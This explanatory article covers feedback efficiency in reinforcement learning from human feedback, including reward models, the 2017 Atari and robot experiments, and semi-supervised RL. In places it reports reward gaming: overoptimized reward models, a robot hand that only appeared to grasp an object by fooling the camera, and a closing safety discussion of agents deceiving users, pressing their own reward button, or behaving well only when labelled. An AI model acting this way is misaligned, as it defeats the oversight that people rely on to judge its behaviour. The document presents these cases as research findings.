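# Feedback efficiency: training AI agents with human judgements on a small part of their behaviour

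## Why human evaluation is scarce and how feedback is counted

In machine learning, feedback efficiency is how well an agent performs for a given number of human judgements or a given amount of human time. The term is used in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. When nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, a person has to judge it, for example by deciding whether a simulated robot has done a proper backflip or whether a short story is good.

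An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a numerical score for what it has just done. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is its rule for choosing actions. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game of Pong. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

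In a video game, the program keeps the score, so no person has to supply the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say it is usually impractical for a person to watch the agent and score each action instead. People find it hard to give numbers consistently, and the agent would have to wait for each one. But the main obstacle is the amount of work, because agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained agents on people's choices between short video clips. They estimated that human feedback would become practical only if the amount required fell by several orders of magnitude.

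Language models also produce output faster than people can judge it. In one training set-up in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a Chinese reasoning model, the model answers 32 questions 16 times each at every training step, which makes 512 outputs, some of them very long. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took about 57 seconds to judge each chatbot reply. At that pace, one person would need about eight hours to judge the outputs of a single training step, and a run has hundreds of steps.

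A program can check the answer to a maths problem, so training on maths problems can work without human readers, but short stories and research plans have no such checker. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models on both, and training directly on an expert's scores took up to about 100,000 scored samples. The "expert" was a stronger language model, so the scores were synthetic labels. A label is one recorded judgement, and a synthetic label comes from a program or model that stands in for a person. A human expert who spent ten minutes on each sample would need more than eight years of full-time work to score 100,000 of them.

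### Judgements that do not keep

Scarcity would matter less if people could judge once and store the results. In image classification, someone pays for a large set of labelled photographs, and later models train on it. *Efficient feedback*, an early essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, explains why this does not work for agents. When the range of possible outputs is large, judgements apply to the outputs of the system being trained, and another system will produce different ones. An agent also changes its surroundings as it acts, so two agents soon face different situations and need different feedback.

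His example is a system that answers questions. One could train it on a database of human answers, which anyone can reuse, but then every answer that differs from the human one counts as worthless, however good it is. The system has to answer as a person would, even where a stiff, formulaic reply would be clearer, and it never learns to do better than the people who wrote the database. In a real conversation it will also get questions that the database does not contain, for instance from users trying to explain its mistakes to it. Scoring the system's own answers removes all these faults, but the scores apply only to that system at that stage of its training. As it improves, it gives new answers, and somebody has to score those too.

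Old judgements can be partly reused. Kaufmann and colleagues list methods that carry preferences learned on earlier tasks over to new ones. But each new agent still needs new feedback, often several times during its training.

Christiano proposed three remedies. The most direct, which he called learning to give feedback, is to train an evaluator to predict the person's ratings and use it to grade most of the agent's output, while the evaluator and the agent both continue to learn. Researchers now call the evaluator a reward model. Christiano left open whether it should use scores or comparisons, which are labels that mark which of two pieces of behaviour is better. He saw one advantage in comparisons, which is that they stay true as the system improves and standards rise. With scores, an answer that earned eight out of ten early in training may deserve four later, and someone then has to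 adjust the whole scale. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that each comparison conveys rather little information.

His next suggestion is active learning, which means asking about the cases most likely to be informative instead of a random sample. For agents, this is query selection, or choosing which behaviour a person will judge. The last remedy is semi-supervised learning, which combines a few judged cases with many unjudged ones. Christiano also proposed a reinforcement learning version, in which the agent sees its reward on only some of its episodes.

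These remedies overlap. An agent with a reward model is already semi-supervised in a sense, because the judged episodes train the reward model and the agent still practises on the rest. Christiano considered active and semi-supervised learning standard topics, but thought agents gave them an unusual twist, in that feedback on the current agent's behaviour is scarce even though ordinary labelled data may be plentiful.

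He also cared about the expense because he thought that training methods with more human involvement tend to be better for keeping AI systems under control. If that involvement is expensive, developers will move towards methods that use less of it, and researchers will struggle even to run experiments on methods that use more.

### Labels, bits, minutes and money

How much feedback a method seems to need depends a good deal on the unit used to count it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with roughly 5,000 labels. They also described the feedback in their experiments as covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The labels took about five hours of human work, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

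The percentage of an agent's behaviour that people have judged is the least useful measure, although it sounds the most impressive. If the same agent practises for twice as long on the same 5,000 labels, the percentage halves, but people have spent just as much time labelling.

Counting labels is better, and most experiments do it, but the count ignores how long each label takes to give. The 2017 experiments gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on the same approach, but they took less than ten times as much human time, because people compared clips (short segments of behaviour, here one or two seconds long) instead of entire runs. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns robots that work alongside people, describes a similar trade-off in which good-or-bad ratings are quick to give but the robot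 needs more of them.

Bits, the units of information theory, come closer to measuring what a learner gains from an answer. On average, a yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. If the learner could already predict the answer with 90% confidence, it gains less than half a bit. Questions with more possible answers can provide more information, but they take longer to answer.

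Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured both sides of this trade-off on a small problem. Their program learns to tell positive words from negative ones and chooses which words to ask about. It can ask a person to label a word, to pick the most positive (or most negative) of four words and label it, or to rank four words and mark where the positive ones end. The table shows how much feedback the program needed to reach 75% accuracy with each kind of question. The last column is the number of answers multiplied by the seconds per answer.

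| Question | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the cut-off | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, but picking takes slightly less total time, and plain labelling takes the longest. This is because picking can deliver at most 0.46 bits per second, compared with 0.40 for ranking and 0.23 for plain labelling. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore let their program choose questions by expected information per second, which cut the learning time by more than 57% compared with well-chosen plain labels.

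The four minutes should not be given much weight. The response times came from real people, but the answers came from a simulation based on human ratings, and sorting words is very different from training an agent. Still, a lead of almost two and a half to one disappeared once time was counted.

*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) argued for reporting human time because it is the limiting resource. Its method displayed an agent's states on a screen, with similar states close together, and the user circled groups of states and ranked them. Ranking groups once produces many comparisons between individual states, so the number of comparisons would be an almost meaningless measure of human effort. On a simulated arm, the method took 1,330 seconds to match the best result that comparing states one pair at a time reached in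 3,345 seconds. On a simulated running robot, the figures were 1,800 and 12,489 seconds.

Those are savings of about 2.5 and 7 times, though the comparison was not quite even. The rival method used comparisons of single frozen states, and the 2017 experiments had found that clips work much better than single frames. But Zhang and colleagues were generous in giving the rival method error-free answers at an assumed three seconds each. Most of their results come from a simulated user, with times calibrated on real people.

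Measuring feedback in money rather than minutes puts people and computers on the same scale, which is useful because many methods save labels by spending more on computing. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label costs $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from a language model. But the human figure was based on a price per word for routine classification, and it left out the training of annotators and the higher fees of experts.

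### When each judgement is slow

People in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to choose between two clips. Judging the chatbot replies in *PERSONAJUDGE* took nearly a minute, or about six minutes when the judges also explained their reasons aloud. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on professional work from 44 occupations. Experts compared finished work such as reports and slide decks, and each comparison took over an hour on average, roughly a thousand times as long as a choice between two clips.

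Beyond a certain point, a person cannot judge the work alone, however long they take, and needs help from the AI itself. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to organise that help. Suppose the agent has to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The overseer (whoever judges or teaches the agent) starts as a single person who has no time to read it all. So the person splits the question up, asking one copy of the current agent which components have no backup, another which deadlines depend on outside suppliers, and so on, and then combines the replies into an answer. This is called amplification, and it makes the person a stronger but slower overseer.

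Distillation recovers the speed. A fast agent learns to give directly the answer that the person and the copies reached together, or to produce work that they would approve. The improved agent then supplies the copies for the next round. Each judgement takes more human time and computation with this method, because the person has to think of good sub-questions, read the replies and weigh them up, and every reply requires a run of the agent. With six sub-questions at two minutes each and three minutes to combine the results, one judgement takes 15 minutes, over two hundred times as long as a choice between clips. Old judgements may also become outdated sooner, because the overseer includes copies of the agent and so improves along with it.

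In recursive oversight, AI systems trained under oversight help to oversee the next system or a harder task. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied this to novels. The model first learned to summarise short passages. People then judged its summaries of longer sections by reading the passage summaries instead of the text, and so on up to the whole book. Having judges read each book would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. Help from AI can therefore make a hard judgement much cheaper, but that judgement can still cost far more than the quick choices on which researchers have measured most savings in feedback.

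If a method still cuts the number of labels by the same factor when judgements are slow and expensive, it becomes more valuable, because each label avoided saves more time and money. But the reduced number can still be too large. The 5,000 labels that took five hours for an Atari game would take two and a half working years at an hour each. The number needed may also rise, because harder tasks may require more labels and slow judgements are not always reliable. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

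## Learning a reward function from a few hundred comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons were enough to train agents with deep neural networks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists their paper as the primary reference for the field's origins. The agents were small by today's standards, but researchers still turn comparisons into rewards in much the same way.

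The idea was older. In TAMER, a method from 2009, people scored an agent's actions and a program fitted a reward model to the scores. Other researchers had asked people to compare whole runs, but on small problems, some with only four degrees of freedom, where the researchers could list in advance the features that might matter. Two of the three peer reviewers of Christiano and colleagues' paper thought the method added little to this earlier work. The paper's contribution was to apply the idea to larger problems. Its agents controlled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom or played Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and the researchers did not choose features for the reward model.

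### Acting, comparing and refitting

The method uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run at the same time.

In the first process, the agent acts in its environment, the reward model scores every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward. The second process takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who marks one clip as better, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the pairs marked "can't tell". The third process refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. All three run in parallel, so the agent keeps practising while the person decides.

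Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen", with a line or two on what counts as good. In the game Breakout, for example, it was good to hit the ball and break the coloured blocks, and bad to let the ball fall. Before judging a game, they played it for five minutes.

The agent moves at random at first, so the first comparisons are between clips of random movement. A quarter of the comparisons for each robot came from this stage, as did 500 of those for each Atari game. The program then requested comparisons less often, with about half as many per step once training had run for twice as long. The early comparisons reduce the risk that the agent learns pointless behaviour from an untrained reward model, and the later ones cover situations that the agent reaches only after it has improved.

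Christiano and colleagues also removed hints about the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, because a reward model could simply have learned to read it. They hid the ends of episodes, because ending the game whenever the player dies reveals that dying is bad.

### From comparisons to rewards

The person judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward for every step. To connect the two, the program adds up the predicted rewards of all the steps in each clip. If the sums are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

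P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the sums are 3 and 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, so P is 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88. P depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Comparisons therefore do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and the program shifts and rescales the predictions before the agent uses them.

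Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer, and the total loss is the sum over all comparisons. In the example, if the person picks clip 1, the loss is 0.13, and training slightly raises the rewards in clip 1 and lowers those in clip 2. If the person picks clip 2, which the model rated less likely, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the rewards in the opposite direction, about seven times as strongly. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip and moves the two sums of rewards closer together.

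If a robot is upright in many winning clips and few losing ones, the upright steps end up with higher rewards, even though no single comparison shows which step made the winning clip better.

People also press the wrong key, even when the right answer is obvious, and the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. If the sums differ by 10, the worse clip has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and one slip adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to 0.9P + 0.05. The 0.88 in the example becomes 0.84. No answer can now have a probability below 0.05, so a slip adds at most about 3 to the loss. Answering at random 10% of the time means being wrong 5% of the time, which was about right or slightly optimistic. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*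 (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the 2017 paper, found that its annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs.

A few hundred examples are not much for a neural network, so Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the agent received the average of their normalised predictions. To choose which pairs of clips to ask a person about, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, used each model to predict the person's choice, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

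### Do people add up rewards?

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. One of the 2017 reviewers suspected that people also consider the position the agent is in when the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption and found it flawed.

Suppose an agent loses one point at every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each begin five steps from the goal and last two steps. The agent walks towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the formula gives both clips an equal chance of being preferred, though nearly everyone would prefer the first.

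Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the clips by regret, which measures how far each one falls short of the best possible behaviour. When each action has only one possible outcome, regret is the value of the starting position minus both the clip's total reward and the value of the final position. The value of a position is the best total reward the agent can still get from there, which is −5 at the start. Walking towards the goal leaves the agent three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Walking away leaves it seven steps away, so the regret is 4. Using negative regret in place of the sum of rewards gives the first clip a 0.98 probability of being preferred.

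In a simple grid world, regret predicted people's real choices better than summed reward, and it led to better policies. Knox and colleagues also proved that if people did choose by summed reward, even unlimited comparisons might not identify the best behaviour in some settings. Collecting more labels does not reliably correct for a wrong preference model.

The 2017 experiments may have limited the damage by instructing contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there, which is close to asking them to add up the rewards. But asking people to judge by regret may work better. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught some people to judge by regret and others by summed reward. Labels from the regret group led to near-optimal behaviour more often than labels from a control group, while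 labels from the summed-reward group did comparatively badly. The drawback of judging by regret is that people have to recognise good play, which is harder in a field they do not know.

### Eight robots and seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method mainly on tasks with a known reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. They also used this function to produce synthetic labels, with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

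On eight simulated robot tasks, people gave 700 labels per task and the program gave 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. The exception was a many-legged robot called Ant, where human labels worked clearly better. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful step towards running.

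With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. One reviewer found this hard to believe, because the labels were only comparisons of that same reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a success, which gives the agent earlier hints, but this did not satisfy the reviewer. Matthew Rahtz, who reproduced the method independently, provided some informal support for their explanation. In the notes to his code, *learning from human preferences*, he reported that a model trained on synthetic labels for Pong seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives points only for winning a rally.

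The Atari games were harder, and people gave 5,500 labels for each of the seven. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert they learned more slowly but eventually came close, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up. The 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones.

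In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. For Qbert, where the player jumps on blocks to change their colour, this applies only to training with human labels. The agent trained that way never got past the first level, but with 5,500 synthetic labels it scored about 13,000 points. The method could therefore learn the game, but people probably found such short clips of it confusing. The verdict seems harsh for Breakout, where the agent scored 20 with synthetic labels and 50 when it had enough of them. By comparison, the expert player whose recorded games Ibarz and colleagues used as demonstrations averaged 38.

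In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the game's own reward. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent exploring at random hardly ever manages, so the agent trained on the game's reward learned little. Synthetic labels did not help, because they reflect the same reward. But people tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards overtaking.

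Each curve for human labels, on robots and games alike, comes from a single training run, while the synthetic curves average five runs for each robot and three for each game. Reinforcement learning results can vary greatly from run to run. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, took a setting that had worked on a very simple task, ran it three more times and saw it succeed only once. A result from human labels on any one task, good or bad, could therefore be partly luck, so the overall pattern across the fifteen tasks is more trustworthy.

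Christiano and colleagues tried the method on three tasks that have no reward function, which is the kind of task it is meant for. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

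These results are the most striking in the paper but also the least rigorous. The researchers gave the labels themselves, and because they had no true reward to measure against, the evidence consists of videos. A person watching clips can also be fooled. OpenAI described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to see.

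### What "less than 1%" means

Based on figures in the appendix of the 2017 paper, people saw about 0.55% of an Atari agent's training. The agent trained for 50 million steps. People gave 5,500 labels, each covering two clips of 25 steps, so they saw 275,000 steps in total. At the game's speed of 15 steps per second, the agent played for about 926 hours and people saw about five of them.

In the shorter projects, people saw slightly more than 1% of the agent's behaviour. For the backflip, they compared 900 pairs of clips. Each clip lasted about a second and a half, for a total of 45 minutes of footage. The agent practised for about 70 hours, so people saw 1.1% of its practice. For driving level with other cars, the share was at least 1.6%. People gave far fewer labels in these cases than for a standard Atari game, but the agents also practised for much less time.

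Christiano and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives a smaller figure, about 0.1%, for the share of the agent's behaviour that people saw, and Leike and colleagues used the same number. It does not fit the Atari experiments, where people saw more than five times that share.

In the paper's conclusion, Christiano and colleagues also claimed that a separate reward model reduces human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand. They did not show how they arrived at this figure, which depends on what one counts. The Atari agents took about 9,100 steps for every label, but each label covered 50 steps, so people saw one step in every 182. The reduction is therefore a factor of about 9,100 if one counts labels and 182 if one counts the steps people saw, and a thousand lies between the two. Both figures are relative to a person watching everything the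 agent does, which nobody would attempt. At the US minimum wage, the 926 hours of watching would cost about $6,700.

The five hours of labelling cost about $36 and the computing $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. On these figures, halving the number of labels would save $18 out of $61. But if the judge were an expert paid $100 an hour, labelling would cost $500, and halving the number of labels would save $250 out of $525.

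### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by running ablations, in which they removed or replaced one part and retrained. They used synthetic labels, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game.

Comparing single frames instead of clips gave much worse results on the robot tasks, and matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The best length depends on how long people take to judge a clip. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, and Christiano and colleagues found that cutting clips below one or two seconds saved hardly any time. Above that length, the time to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length. They therefore chose roughly the shortest clips for which this was true.

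Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing comparisons with scores, training the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, scores worked much worse than comparisons, even though a score contains more information and these scores had no errors. This is probably because rewards in those tasks vary greatly in size, which makes the exact numbers hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the program reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. Human scores would probably have done worse still, since the researchers found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

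However, a comparison doesn't record how much better one option is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues pointed out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. In Seaquest, their agents never learned to bring divers to the surface, partly because the labels did not record how much more this was worth than shooting enemies.

Choosing questions by the disagreement within the ensemble contributed little to the 2017 results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did not improve results and slowed training, and Rahtz had a better chance of success with random pairs and a single reward model. He wondered whether asking about the most uncertain clips concentrates the labels on strange behaviour and leaves too few for ordinary situations. Later researchers have had more success with choosing questions.

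### Adding demonstrations

At the start of training, an agent may never do anything worthwhile, which leaves the person nothing useful to compare. Ibarz and colleagues also estimated that comparisons give the learner only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work. They therefore first trained the agent to imitate existing recordings of an expert player, using three to nine episodes per game, and then trained it from comparisons as before.

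They tested this on nine Atari games with between 1,133 and 6,800 labels, most of them synthetic. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. The gain was greatest in games where random play achieves nothing, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from comparisons alone. On Qbert, agents did better with demonstrations and 1,133 labels than with 6,800 labels alone. Adding about 1,000 comparisons to demonstrations was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

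The program could also produce labels without human judgement, by pairing a clip of the expert with an early clip of the agent and marking the expert's as better. These labels helped in the three games that are hardest to explore, but did harm in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, which is to send the ball through a gap so that it bounces around behind the wall of blocks. In Enduro, the expert played rather badly, and the demonstrations themselves held the agent back.

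Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusted the policy directly, with one that estimates the value of each action. The table shows the scores of both versions with synthetic labels and no demonstrations.

| Game | 2017 method, 3,300 labels | 2017 method, 5,500 labels | 2018 method, 3,400 labels | 2018 method, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
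| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Changing the algorithm made a bigger difference on BeamRider and Enduro than adding thousands of labels. With the newer algorithm, agents trained with twice as many labels scored lower on BeamRider and Qbert. The number of labels an agent needs therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task, and some poor results that seem to come from too little feedback are due to a weak algorithm.

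Real people did about as well as the program in most of the games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because they tried to help the agent. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. The same habit of rewarding progress had produced the best results from human feedback in 2017, on Ant and Enduro.

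### Labels have to arrive during training

In the most important ablation in the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning, while the agent was still playing badly, and then let it train on the finished reward model. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

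The early clips had come from a clumsy agent, so the reward model had learned only part of what makes good play. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no one had judged, and the model had to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explained that it can predict too high a reward in those situations, which then draws the agent towards them. If people are still labelling, their comparisons correct the mistake. Someone sees a clip of the endless rally next to a clip of a winning shot and prefers the shot, and the predicted reward for the rally falls.

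Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from a successful run, trained on 6,800 labels, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the new agent had a good reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better than the original training in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward went up while the real score collapsed, a failure now known as overoptimization. When people kept labelling during training, the agents sometimes went wrong for a while, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the reward model only when it was frozen.

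A reward model trained this way is thus reliable mainly for the behaviour of the agent that learned alongside it. Paul Christiano had described this problem in his essay on Arbital, where feedback applies to the current system and the next one needs more. Rahtz's Enduro agent was an exception, since he could retrain it from saved comparisons in about half an hour, instead of two and a half hours with new ones. But his task was very simple, and he noted that the comparisons covered nearly every position the car could take on the track.

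The timing of labels also matters for language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot with the same Bradley–Terry formula. Their best method, which updated both the chatbot and the reward model after every 64 labels, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a level that took more than 200,000 when all the labels were collected on the original model's answers. Some of the gain came from choosing better questions, but updating during training brought a large improvement even with random questions. The labels came from another reward model, which stood in for human judges.

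Someone therefore has to be available to judge at intervals throughout the agent's training. In the 2018 experiments, people labelled a new batch of clips about every six hours, and the agent took around 1.2 million steps between batches.

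## Learning from episodes that no human has scored

Paul Christiano proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning in a 2016 essay, a year before the experiments on robots and Atari games. The agent sees its reward only in labelled episodes, but its rewards in unlabelled episodes still count, so it has to do well in every episode.

Episodes can be labelled at random, each with the same small chance (say 1%), or the agent can choose which ones to ask about. In both cases, the simplest approach is to ignore the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but an agent with labels on 1% of its episodes then needs about a hundred times as many episodes. The challenge is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label.

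An agent can often learn with feedback on fewer episodes if it practises for longer. Christiano therefore suggested scoring algorithms by N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes, F is the number with feedback, and a lower score is better. An agent that needs 10,000 episodes, 100 of them with feedback, scores 110,000, while one that needs only 5,000 episodes but gets feedback on all of them scores about 5 million. The 1,000 is a rough guess at how many times more it costs to have a person judge an episode than to simulate one.

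Several of the algorithms he proposed begin with a predictor, which works like the reward model in the 2017 experiments. The agent can train it on fewer labels by using standard semi-supervised methods, which look for patterns in the unlabelled data, or by requesting labels when something notable has happened. His other suggestions use unlabelled episodes to learn what follows from each action. An agent that has been rewarded once for reaching a door can use any number of unlabelled episodes to learn which routes lead there. It can use this information to improve its estimates of how good each position is, or to build a model of its surroundings for planning.

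### Correcting a predictor with a few labels

An agent that learns from predictions alone will also learn from their mistakes. With random labels, however, it can use a predictor without having to trust it. Let R be the true return of an episode, R̂ the prediction, and p the chance of a label. L is 1 if the episode has a label and 0 if it doesn't. The agent then learns from the estimate

R̂ + L(R − R̂)/p.

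In an unlabelled episode, the estimate is the prediction. In a labelled one, the formula adds the prediction's error divided by p, to make up for the errors in unlabelled episodes. If p is 1%, the prediction is 0.8 and the true return is 0.9, the estimate is 0.8 with 99% probability and 0.8 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.8 with 1% probability. The average is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 10.8 = 0.9, which equals the true return.

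The estimate is correct on average however bad the predictor is, so statisticians call it unbiased. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they can measure something easily for everyone but accurately for only a few. Many reinforcement learning algorithms make actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. These algorithms still change the policy in the right direction on average when they use the estimate instead of the return.

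The drawback is that labelling adds noise. L/p has a variance of (1 − p)/p, so the added variance is (1 − p)/p times the mean squared error of the predictions. At p = 1%, the multiplier is 99. Without a predictor, R̂ is always 0, so if the mean squared return is 1, the mean squared error is also 1 and the added variance is 99. A predictor with a mean squared error of 0.04, which is typically wrong by about 0.2, cuts the added variance to about 4.

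To see how this affects the number of labels needed, suppose the returns average zero, so their variance is 1 even when every episode has a label. The table shows what it takes to measure a policy's average return as precisely as 1,000 fully labelled episodes would.

| Labelling | Episodes (N) | Labels (F) | N + 1000F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 1%, no predictor | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,100,000 |
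| 1%, with the predictor | 4,960 | 50 | about 55,000 |
| 0.1%, with the predictor | 40,960 | 41 | about 82,000 |

Labelling only 1% of episodes saves labels only if there is a predictor, in which case the agent needs a twentieth of the labels but five times as much practice. Going from 1% to 0.1% saves just nine more labels and requires 36,000 more episodes. The predictor's accuracy limits the possible saving. Its mean squared error here is 4% of the variance of the returns, so the agent needs at least 4% of the original 1,000 labels, or 40, however small the fraction of episodes labelled. The table also leaves out the labels needed to train the predictor.

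The estimate is unbiased only if the choice of which episodes to label doesn't depend on how well they went. If people prefer to label successes, the corrections will come mostly from good episodes and the estimate will be too high or too low. The agent also must not be able to tell during an episode whether someone will label it, or it could learn to behave well only in episodes that will be labelled. The chance of a label can still vary between episodes, as long as it is known and never zero. For example, a program could request labels for 10% of odd-looking episodes and 0.5% of ordinary ones, then divide each correction by the chance that its episode would be labelled.

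The predictor must not have been trained on the episode whose return it predicts. A neural network can memorise its training examples, which makes R − R̂ zero on the labelled episodes. The correction then disappears, and the agent is left with raw predictions. One remedy is to train the predictor only on earlier episodes. Another is to split the labelled episodes in half, train a predictor on each half, and use each predictor to predict returns for the other half.

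Even then, the correction can come too late. Suppose the agent discovers a trick that the predictor rates at 1 but is worth 0. On average, the agent uses the trick a hundred times before a human labels one of those uses, and that one label produces an estimate of 1 − 1/0.01 = −99. The estimates are correct on average, but by then the agent may have learned the trick thoroughly, and such a large negative number can disrupt the rest of its training.

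The formula also needs a score for each labelled episode. Comparisons don't provide one, so the agents of 2017 learned from uncorrected predictions.

### The reward button as evidence

Christiano was interested in the problem mainly because of safety. If a user rewards an agent by pressing a button whenever the agent does something well, a capable agent may find that it can get more reward by deceiving the user or by pressing the button itself.

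Now suppose that the reward comes from a thorough evaluation, in which someone spends hours investigating what the agent did, and that only one episode in a thousand, chosen at random, is evaluated. The user still presses the button, but the agent now treats a press as evidence about the reward, where before the press was the reward. In most evaluated episodes a press goes with a good result, so the agent learns that a press is a good sign and can use it in the other 999 episodes. The agent no longer gains anything by pressing the button itself, because an evaluator who investigated that episode would give it a low reward.

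An agent trained this way also has a reason to keep its easily obtained signals accurate. A cleaning robot that sweeps dirt under the rug may please its owner at first glance, but a careful inspection would still find the dirt. Hiding the dirt only makes the owner's reaction a worse guide to the robot's reward.

The argument assumes that the thorough evaluation is hard to fool and that the agent can tell an honest press from a dishonest one. If no labelled episode has included tampering, a predictor may well rate every press highly, including the agent's own.

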